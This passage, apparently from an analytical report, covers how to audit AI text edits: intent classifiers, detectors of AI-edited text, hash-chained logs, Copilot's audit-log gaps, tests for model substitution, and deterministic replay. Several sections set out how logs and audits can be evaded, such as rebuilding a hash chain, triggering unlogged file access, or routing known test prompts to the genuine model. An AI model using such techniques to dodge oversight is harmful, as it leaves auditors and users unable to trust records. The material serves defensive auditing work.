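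A language model can assign the labels. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to compare an original answer with a revised one, choose a category and write a short rationale. Three categories concern content (factuality, completeness and logic), three concern style (tone, conciseness and formatting), and one is for no improvement. For the relapse sentence, "conciseness" would be defensible because the edit made the sentence shorter, as the writer had asked. But the edit also made the claim stronger, and the prompt allows only one category. Because the prompt was designed to classify improvements, it also has no category for an edit that makes a text less accurate. *When Models Edit Too Much* allows one code repair to belong to several categories of excess. An auditor of prose would also need to be able to give one edit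 several labels, such as "shorter" and "more certain" for the same two words.

Such labels are more trustworthy for some categories than for others. People can usually tell whether a comma was missing, but they differ on whether the meaning changed. As noted earlier, they also agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, which suggests that no classifier can match all of them. The model judges in DELEGATE-52 scored generously, and a classifier that overlooks small damage in the same way will label it as a style change. A deployer could test its classifier by planting known errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes a similar procedure, in which people see a correct answer, a deliberately corrupted one and a note of what was changed, and decide whether the corruption really made the answer wrong or misleading. The deployer should report accuracy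 separately for each label, since a high average could come almost entirely from easy cases such as missing commas.

The word "intention" overstates what the classifier can detect in any case, because it only compares two texts and assigns a purpose that would make sense of the difference. "Conciseness" fits the relapse sentence equally well whether the hedge was removed because of the writer's request, the house-style line, a trained habit or the random draw. The label doesn't identify the cause, but readers will easily take it for an explanation if a tool prints "changed for conciseness" beside the sentence. Comparing many pairs of texts can at least show whether a model's edits lean in one direction, but testing for this requires controlled inputs.

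### When only the finished text survives

Often there is no earlier version to compare. A journal, for example, may receive only the finished manuscript and want to know whether a model edited it. Detection software looks for statistical traces that models leave in wording, and some of it now tries to distinguish AI-edited text from text that a model wrote from scratch.

EditLens scores each text for the extent of AI editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. As the title indicates, models leave a consistent trace in the style of texts they write, but not in texts they only edit.

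Particular words can reveal AI editing. "Notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. None of the 14 style features that the same paper measures captures such words, but EditLens can use them because it takes the text itself as input. These words are useful evidence in long texts or across many texts, but a single "notably" is weak evidence because the author may simply like the word.

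*MixDetect* (2026) analyzes text at the level of individual words. It estimates what share of a text a model has edited (the scope) and how heavily it edited those parts (the intensity), then multiplies the two to get the overall magnitude. In an invented example, a light polish across 90 percent of a text at intensity 0.1 and a heavy rewrite of 10 percent at intensity 0.9 both score 0.09, although an editor would treat them very differently. As it should, the overall score rises after further AI editing and hardly changes when one person edits another's text. It also ranks texts much as EditLens does, with rank correlations of 0.913 and 0.939, but the two detectors could share the same mistakes.

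Results also depend on what a detector is designed to find. *IdeaLens* (2026) looks for ideas that came from a model, whoever worded them. Its test on OpAI-Bench used 4,145 human drafts, each of which went through eight successive model edits. By the end, a model had written almost every word, and only the ideas were still the person's. IdeaLens flagged between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the edited versions at every stage, so it was nearly always right about whose ideas the text contained. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged more versions as the model's share of the prose grew, and reached 48.5 percent. It therefore still missed more than half of the texts at a stage where a model had written almost all the words.

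Some texts, such as peer reviews that a model wrote from a person's notes, have no correct answer to the question "human or AI?". IdeaLens gave these reviews an average 68.5 percent probability of being AI, compared with 77.1 percent for reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone and 4.1 percent for human reviews that a model had polished. Pangram 4 gave the reviews written from notes 89.8 percent. A journal that allows polishing but forbids generated reviews would get quite different results from the two tools, so it would need to define "generated" before choosing one.

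None of this would help much with the relapse sentence. "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients" is seven ordinary words, and the magnitude of the edit is close to zero. Even a perfect detector could establish only that a model had worked on the sentence. It couldn't recover the missing "may", because a cleanly removed word leaves no trace in the finished text. An old draft attached to an email would quickly show the deletion, provided that nobody had altered the draft since.

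## Can the record be trusted?

A log can mislead an auditor if someone alters an entry after it is written, if an event is missing, or if an entry was false from the start. After a complaint about the relapse sentence, the deployer in the running example could change the logged request to "Make this sentence more concise and confident", so that the writer seems to have asked for the stronger claim. The tool might have failed to log the house-style line. Or the log might show that the writer approved the sentence at 14:05 when a colleague was using her account. Good technical defences exist against alteration, but they do very little about missing or false entries.

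### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

The usual defence uses hashes, the fingerprints that Reactant stores for its background files. Changing even a comma in a text gives it a completely different hash, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

A hash chain computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

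h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the i-th entry, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. For three entries from the running example, with invented hashes cut to four characters, the chain could look like this:

| i | Entry e_i | h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, writer's request: "Make this sentence more concise" | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, model's output: "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients" | b240 |
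| 3 | 14:05, writer's decision: accepted without changes | 93fa |

The software hashes the starting value together with the request and gets 7c1e. It then hashes 7c1e with the model's output to get b240, and b240 with the decision to get 93fa. An auditor can repeat these steps at any time and compare the results with the stored hashes.

If the deployer now adds "and confident" to the request, the auditor's calculation gives, say, 41d9 instead of 7c1e. The deployer could replace the stored 7c1e with 41d9, but then b240 no longer matches, because the software computed it from 7c1e. If the deployer replaces b240 too, 93fa no longer matches. But a deployer that controls the whole log can recompute every hash from the changed entry onward, and the rebuilt chain will pass every check.

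An outsider must therefore hold the latest hash. If the tool had sent 93fa to the journal or to an independent timestamping service at 14:06, the outsider's copy would expose the change, because the rebuilt chain ends in a different value. The outsider doesn't need to see the manuscript, since one hash covers all the entries before it. The hash doesn't protect later entries, so a tool that sends one once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting. The outside copy also reveals when someone has deleted the last entry, which the chain alone wouldn't show because every remaining hash still matches.

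*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source library that builds such a chain for AI-assisted work in regulated fields. The library records six kinds of event: source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can trace an accepted sentence back to the material behind it. For confidential documents, the library can store a hash in place of the text.

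Nakrani tested the library with 500 random trials of each of four changes: editing an event, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. Verification caught all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani acknowledges, this result follows from the design, and the trials mainly confirm that the program has no obvious bug. Recording an event takes about 22 microseconds with the hashes and 0.24 without them, a negligible difference compared with the time a model takes to answer. Checking 100,000 events takes 1.2 seconds.

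At the speed Nakrani measured for a trail of 100,000 entries, a forger could rebuild the whole trail in about four seconds. AuditWeave can't detect this by itself, and Nakrani leaves keeping an outside copy of the latest hash to future work. He also assumes that the software records events honestly. If a colleague used the writer's account, the chain would preserve the wrong name. A second log kept by another party can help reveal false entries. For example, the provider's record of the instructions it received might not match the deployer's record of what it sent.

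### The gap in Copilot's log

A chain also can't reveal an event that never entered it, and ordinary users may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a fault of this kind. According to Microsoft's documentation, an audit record should refer to the files that Copilot used for an answer. On 4 July 2025, while trying to trigger log entries to test a product, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without logging that it had used the file. He found that a user could cause the gap deliberately and that it also occurred by chance.

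Korman describes what happened in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. He reported the fault to Microsoft at once. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from the 18th. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the fault to customers.

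Korman had also asked for a CVE, a public identifier for a known security flaw. In the reply he quotes, Microsoft's security team wrote that it assigns CVEs when customers must act to protect themselves, and that here the fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this wasn't Microsoft's published policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. The team then explained that it had rated this flaw "important", one step below "critical".

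Korman concedes that this answer is consistent with the policy, but he objects to the policy itself. The general rules for CVEs, which Microsoft quotes in the same announcement, also recommend a CVE when someone other than the supplier has to assess the risk. An organisation that had relied on its log to show who opened a confidential file would want to make that assessment. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that a patch closes completely, but it is much weaker for a faulty log, because customers may keep using the old entries as evidence in investigations or lawsuits for years.

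It is less clear how much was missing from each record. Korman writes that the log was "empty", but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The difference matters because an investigator could still tell from such an event that someone used Copilot, and when. When the same site repeated the test after the fix, the new record listed the files. Korman gives no count of affected records. He infers from how easily the fault occurred that most customers' logs were probably wrong.

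The fault was also older than his report. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found it a year earlier and, according to heise's *AI assistant*, warned about it publicly in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If Copilot had taken the relapse sentence from an old press release during that year, the log might not have named the press release, and a hash chain would not have revealed the omission.

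Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports further gaps in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In August 2025, the tool was failing to log four administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. They included publishing a new version of an agent, which could carry a new hidden instruction, and switching off the detailed logging of conversations. Someone could therefore have turned off that logging without the change being recorded. Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November, Datadog found that two of the actions were again not being logged in its tests, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

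Korman and Datadog both found these gaps by performing a known action and then looking for it in the log. A deployer can run the same check, and should repeat it after every update because two of Datadog's events disappeared again.

### Is the named model the one that ran?

The model's name is harder for a deployer to check than most other entries because it usually comes from the provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why it might be wrong. A provider could save money by running a smaller model, or a quantised one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. It might also send requests to another version when its servers are busy. An investigator who then tested the named model to see how often it drops a hedge would be testing the wrong model.

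Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could often give their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A system prompt could also make them claim to be a different model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many outputs instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

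MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The outputs y and y′ come from the trusted copy, z and z′ come from the service, and E is the average over pairs. The function k measures how alike two outputs are, here by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, an output resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the distance is zero.

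In an invented example, outputs are compared word by word and only two are possible, the original relapse sentence and the shortened one. Two copies of the original match in eight positions, and two copies of the shortened sentence match in seven. The original and shortened sentences match in only two, because "may" pushes every later word one place along. Suppose the trusted copy keeps the hedge in 40 percent of runs and the service keeps it in 10 percent. The average number of matches is then 4.76 between two runs of the trusted copy, 6.11 between two runs of the service, and 4.94 between one run of each. The distance is 4.76 + 6.11 − 2 × 4.94 = 0.99.

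Even samples from the same source differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large those differences can be. One method is to shuffle the outputs between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. This keeps false alarms to about 5 percent if the auditor uses the same settings as the provider.

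With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test by Gao and colleagues detected quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their wording at a median rate of 77.4 percent. Complete swaps of one model for another were easier to detect. Even in a harder version that compared characters, the test detected every swap except those within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75 percent for some pairs.

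In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag shows that the outputs differ from those of Meta's published model, which a wrongly implemented setting could also cause, so it doesn't prove a swap. But some services were as far from the published model as an entirely different model would have been. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed, which the paper discloses.)

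The test is much less useful when a provider substitutes only some answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 percent of a model's outputs with those of a quantised version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged the original. For smaller models, it usually missed the quantised version even when that version produced every answer. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Using a deployer's own editing requests as test prompts would make this tactic harder.

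Tests for model swaps can also wrongly flag honest providers, who may run the same model with different software, sampling settings or hidden instructions. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that tests based on a single reference configuration can mistake these legitimate differences for a swap. Even a hidden instruction about confident writing could change the outputs. Newer tests are designed to allow for such differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings tends to shift the whole batch together, whereas a substitute model leaves individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature.

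Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, examine which tools a model chooses to call instead of its text, which suits editing agents that issue commands. Their test caught the substitution in all 630 pairs of models they tried. When they added a hidden system prompt to the genuine model, the test raised a false alarm 7 percent of the time. That is impressive, but a provider would still face many false accusations if thousands of honest customers each ran the test. *CertClaim* raises the same objection as it does for text, that new instructions or settings can change the choice of tools.

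Almost all of these methods need reference answers from a trusted source. For an open model such as Llama, an auditor can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) to generate them. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal that the model has changed but not which model it was originally. Someone who edits in a word processor has even less access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see a fixed interface and control neither the prompts nor the sampling.

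Another limit is that these tests assess a service from a batch of answers, whereas the log entry describes one request at 14:02. A service that passes on Friday may have used another model on Tuesday, and a single seven-word sentence is far too short to show which model wrote it.

### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can supply evidence about a single request by returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. An auditor with the same weights can calculate these values independently and compare. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods they tested, though the values vary slightly with the hardware and software even when the model is the same. But not all providers return these values. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

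*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of a model's overall distribution from checks that use a shared sampling seed. A seed is the number from which software generates its "random" draws, so anyone who knows it can repeat them. In the example of the lost "may", the invented probabilities were 0.60 for "reduces", 0.30 for "may" and 0.10 for "can". One way to sample is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "reduces" below 0.60, "may" from 0.60 to 0.90, and "can" above that. If the seed gives 0.72, the claimed model should have written "may", so a log that shows "reduces" is evidence against the claimed model or the claimed settings.

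One mismatch proves little, because small numerical differences between machines can change the result of a borderline draw, but mismatches throughout a long document would be hard to explain that way. The check requires the provider to reveal the seed and the sampling procedure, and the auditor to have the weights and the complete context. The auditor must also pay for the computing needed to run the model over the text again. For a closed model, an independent auditor would probably have to do the check under a confidentiality agreement.

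Cryptographic proofs would let an auditor confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without needing the model's weights. The provider attaches a mathematical proof to the output, and anyone can check it with practically no risk of error. However, generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, and commercial language models are far larger.

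Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that outside software can't read or change. The chip computes hashes of the program and weights loaded into it and signs them. A user can compare the signed hashes with those published for the model. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure version produced 3 percent fewer tokens per second and took 16 percent longer to return the first one. With a single request, it produced 15 percent fewer tokens per second and took 9 percent longer to return the first. A provider can tolerate these slowdowns, though large models run across many chips and might behave differently.

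This approach compares exact hashes, so it has no statistical false-alarm rate, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider must also adopt it, and somebody must publish hashes for the model and the software around it, preferably with the software's source code. For a closed model, a matching hash would show that the provider ran the version it had registered under that name, but not how that version behaves. If the deployer saved the signed measurement in its log with the response, an auditor could at least trace the relapse sentence to one exact version of the model.

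## Can the edit be run again from the record?

Even if the log identifies the exact version of the model that wrote the relapse sentence, an investigator may want to rerun the edit. But replaying the recorded request can fail to reproduce the edit, even when every entry in the record is accurate.

### What has to stay the same

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a model's output as

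y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt (for an edit, the whole context), s is the random seed, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment: the exact build of the serving software, the type of chip, and how the model is divided among several chips. T holds technical settings that their own system fixes in advance. B is the state of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. For the running example, a replay would need the following:

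| What has to match | In the running example | Who could supply it later |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Document, request, house-style line, two style-guide pages | Deployer, if it kept the text; provider for any instructions of its own |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 1; the record has no seed | Deployer or provider |
| Weights | The exact build of the model | Provider, unless the weights are public |
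| Software and chips | Version, type and number | Whoever runs the model |
| Batch | Other customers' requests at 14:02 | Practically nobody |

Without the seed, a replay makes a fresh random draw, so it could keep the word "may" this time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the draw but doesn't completely remove the problem, because of the factor in the last row. Other customers' requests can affect the writer's sentence because computers round numbers, whereas in exact arithmetic those requests would have no effect.

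### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A computer stores fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the score of "reduces" is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100 (invented numbers). Adding them in that order gives 0, because 100.4 is rounded to 100, but adding 100 and −100 first gives 0.4.

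| Order | After the first step | Score of "reduces" |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) − 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 0 |
| (100 − 100) + 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If "may" scores 0.2 in either order, greedy decoding picks "may" in the first case and "reduces" in the second. The two tokens are nearly tied, since exact scores of 0.4 for "reduces" and 0.2 for "may", with no other candidates, would give probabilities of 55 and 45 percent at temperature 1. Rounding errors in a real model are usually much too small to affect which token is picked, and with the 0.60 and 0.30 assumed earlier, they would almost never do so.

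Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order of additions to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The routines that do the server's arithmetic may split one long sum among several cores and then add up the parts when there are few requests, but can give each core a whole sum when there are many. Rounding can therefore differ between a request sent on a busy afternoon and its replay at midnight, even though the deployer sent identical text. The paper rejects a popular explanation for language models, that the order changes because a chip's many cores finish at slightly different times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same numbers every time.

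Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

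Thinking Machines fixed this by replacing the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch-invariant. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the model ran slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after one improvement, which is still about 60 percent longer than with the standard software. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the fix.

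A one-sentence edit gives the model far fewer chances to diverge than the test that produced eighty answers. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared 512 tokens of output. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most pairs of outputs diverged almost at once. A rewritten manuscript is thus much harder to reproduce exactly than the relapse sentence. Neither experiment involved editing, though, where the source text probably makes the two versions converge again.

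### Servers that repeat themselves

Anyone who runs an open model can now switch off most of this variation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, both have deterministic modes. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta. The example given there uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so a deployer that records the seed can make an edit repeatable without giving up sampling.

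The objection to these modes has been that they slow the server down. Gond and colleagues measured a server that handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When just one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed them all, and the total fell by 56 percent to about 415. Their own system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two results differ. Only requests that need repeatability are checked, and more than half of the checked requests never have to go back. Gond and colleagues list auditing among the uses, and the design suits it because a deployer could turn the check on only for texts that need it, such as medical manuscripts.

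Xin and colleagues keep most of the speed in another way. They let the server use fast routines but fix which ones it will use before it starts work, so the batch no longer affects the choice. On two open models, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. (They also found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.) *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to standard shapes, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size, so both can reuse existing routines.

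*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant routines with "minimal performance overhead" at the scale of a commercial model. The developers built them for debugging and consistent training, not as a replay service for customers. These measurements all come from developers testing their own systems. Still, the objection that replay would be too slow is weaker than it was in 2025.

The guarantees are narrow. The one in *Detent* holds only while the deployment and the fixed settings stay the same, and deployers may well change those settings later because they choose them to suit their traffic. *Vosti* (2026) points out that good routines can't compensate for scheduling or caching software that feeds them different inputs. Dividing the model among a different number of chips can also change the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference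 Mismatch* describes and fixes this problem. A deployer who wants to replay an edit in three years should therefore archive the serving software and its configuration along with the weights, and may also need the same kind of chips in working order.

### What commercial interfaces allow

Customers of a commercial model have much less control, and lately they have been losing some of it. An older OpenAI guide offered "mostly deterministic" outputs to developers who repeated the same seed and settings. Each response included a "system fingerprint", which identified the combination of model weights and server configuration used, so developers could notice when that combination changed. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, warned that responses could vary even when the seed and fingerprint were the same.

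GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. It also does not return log-probabilities, which are required for the strongest software check that Cai and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the interface version dated 21 October 2026. In earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any non-default value for these settings.

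An investigator therefore can't ask these models for greedy decoding, and can only run the request many times and report how often the edit recurs. If "reduces" has a probability of 0.60, a single replay has a 40% chance of failing to reproduce the edit, even if the record is correct.

### Retired models and vanished pages

The model itself eventually becomes unavailable. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model dated September 2025, on 30 November. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026. Both models would therefore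 have lasted less than a year and a half, and a complaint about a published medical paper can easily arrive later than that.

Some models may still be usable after their developer retires them. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model may remain available there a little longer. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, about a model it retired in January 2026, repeats the company's commitment to preserve model weights. Anthropic hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point, but until then only Anthropic could use them to rerun an edit.

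A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI uses the name "chat-latest" for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A log that records only "chat-latest" also needs the date to identify which model was used.

Deployers can avoid this by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra" under its snapshots. Even a specific name does not fully protect against changes. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how they processed images without changing either name. The correction was public and probably did not affect text edits, but an investigator could tell whether a request came before or after it only from the time in the log. It therefore makes sense to archive the provider's list of changes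 too.

The rest of the context can also change. The deployer may have reworded its house style since the edit, so the record needs the text of the system prompt, not just a reference to it. Some OpenAI customers kept reusable prompts on OpenAI's servers, and the company scheduled these for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A log that refers to such a prompt without quoting it would then point to text that is no longer there. Running the same instructions on a newer model isn't an exact substitute either, because GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's interface handles its top-level instructions field.

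Web pages can also change between the edit and the replay. If the log holds only the address of the journal's style guide, a replay will fetch today's guide, which may contain different advice about hedging. If the editing agent searches for material, the investigator has to give it the stored search results and stop it from searching again. If the context included the date, the investigator has to supply the original date.

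### What a match or a mismatch shows

How much a match supports the record depends on what else could have produced the same text. In the earlier example, a deployer alters the logged request to "Make this sentence more concise and confident". Suppose the genuine request produces "reduces" in 60 percent of runs, the altered request in 90 percent, and a request to correct only the spelling in 1 percent. A match is then 60 times as likely under the genuine request as under the spelling request, which is good evidence against a claim that the writer asked only for a spelling check. But the altered request produces a match more often than the genuine one does.

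An exact match over a long passage is much stronger evidence than a match over a short one. If the model's choices in a 200-token paragraph had an average probability of 0.8, an independent run would reproduce the whole paragraph with a probability of about 0.8^200, or 4 in 10^20. That rules out coincidence, but someone could still have made a small change to the record that left the probabilities almost as they were, particularly if the replay uses the original seed. A match also doesn't show when the edit happened or who approved it. A deployer could run any request today, log the result under last year's date, and have a record that replays perfectly. Only a hash that an outsider received at the time would expose the false date.

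A mismatch is harder to interpret. Even an honest record can produce one if random sampling picks a different word, the server is busier, the provider has updated the model, or the record lacks a hidden instruction. Repeating the replay helps somewhat. If the true probability of "reduces" was 0.60, the chance that twenty replays all keep "may" is about one in 90 million, and the investigator should look for a missing input or a changed model. But she doesn't know the true probability. If it was only 0.05, all twenty replays would keep "may" 36 percent of the time. A mismatch is stronger evidence when the deployer runs an archived model in deterministic mode with the recorded seed, because it then means that something in the record, the software or the hardware has changed, though not necessarily that anyone falsified the record.

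A replay that returns the same seven words every time still doesn't show why the model removed the "may". The replayed context includes both the writer's request and the house-style line, so the output would look the same whether one of them caused the deletion or both did. To separate their effects, the investigator has to rerun the edit with one left out.

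## Can changing the inputs show what caused an edit?

Suppose the investigator runs the relapse request 100 times with the full recorded context and 100 times with only the house-style line removed. "May" disappears in 82 of the runs with the line and in 31 of the runs without it. (These counts are illustrative and replace the probabilities assumed earlier.) This is a counterfactual rerun, and it works like a small controlled experiment because the investigator decides which runs contain the line.

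The difference is 51 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give somewhat different counts, so she should also report a margin of error. With p₁ = 0.82, p₀ = 0.31 and n = 100 runs of each kind, the usual 95 percent interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n] = 0.51 ± 0.12

or about 39 to 63 points. The line clearly affects this request. It isn't the whole story, though, since "may" still disappears in almost a third of the runs without it.

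The investigator has to decide beforehand what counts as losing the hedge. "The treatment can reduce relapse" has no "may" but still hedges, and if she classifies such cases after seeing the results, her choices can increase or decrease the measured difference. She should also alternate runs with the line and runs without it. If she does all the runs with the line on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an unannounced change to the model on Monday night would look like an effect of the line.

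### Would this edit have happened anyway?

The experiment shows how the line affects this request in general, but the complaint is about one run, at 14:02, in which the line was present and the model dropped "may". In some runs, the model would drop the word even without the line, and the 14:02 run may have been one of them.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the quantity the investigator needs. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. To see what the reruns reveal about it, imagine 100 possible sets of random numbers that the software could have used. With the line, 82 of them lose "may", and without it 31 do. The counts don't show how far these two groups overlap, because each rerun used new random numbers. The two extremes are:

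| Sets of random numbers that... | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| lose "may" with or without the line | 31 | 13 |
| lose it only with the line | 51 | 69 |
| lose it only without the line | 0 | 18 |
| keep it either way | 18 | 0 |
| Share of the 82 that needed the line | 51/82 = 62% | 69/82 = 84% |

As a formula, with PN for the probability of necessity,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

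So the edit probably needed the line. The probability that it did is between 62 and 84 percent, which leaves a 16 to 38 percent chance that the edit would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or a different kind of data. More runs would only make the estimates of the two end points more precise. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the 62 percent figure is 49 to 72 percent. With 1,000, it would be 58 to 66 percent, but the gap between 62 and 84 percent would remain.

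The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀. The relative risk here is 2.6. Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2, which corresponds to a probability of necessity of at least 50 percent, as the threshold for legal responsibility.

These figures are reliable only if there is no confounding, meaning that the cases with and without the line do not differ in any other way. The reruns meet this condition by design. A comparison of edits in the deployer's log might not meet it. For example, the deployer might add the line only to press material, which already contains many confident sentences.

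Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how misleading an average can be about one case. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the simple calculation gives a 12.5 percent probability that the drug was necessary for a given death. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users do. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people took the drug, 28 would die. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. A deployer could be just as wrong if it measured the line's average effect over all its documents and applied the result to the relapse sentence, so rerunning the exact request is much safer.

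The calculation also assumes that each set of random numbers leads to one output. This seems reasonable for software, which normally generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure, except that busy servers introduce rounding differences. Tian and Pearl name quantum mechanics as the standard exception to the assumption.

The range shrinks to a single number if we also assume that the line never makes the model keep a "may" it would otherwise have removed. The third row of the table is then zero, and the probability of necessity is exactly 62 percent. This assumption, called monotonicity, seems plausible for an instruction to avoid hedging, but it could fail if the line changes an earlier word and leads the model into a sentence that happens to keep "may". Separate runs can't rule that out because they don't show what the model would write using the same random numbers with and without the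 line.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) makes the general point that partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds on the probability that one thing caused another, because it restricts which counterfactuals are possible. With a language model, an investigator may know a good deal about that structure, including how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

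### Keeping the random numbers fixed

Rerunning the model without the line changes both the context and the random draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfactual" only for a comparison that changes the context and keeps the random draw the same. By that definition, the 200 runs are an intervention. They show what tends to happen without the line, but the complaint is about what would have happened on that occasion.

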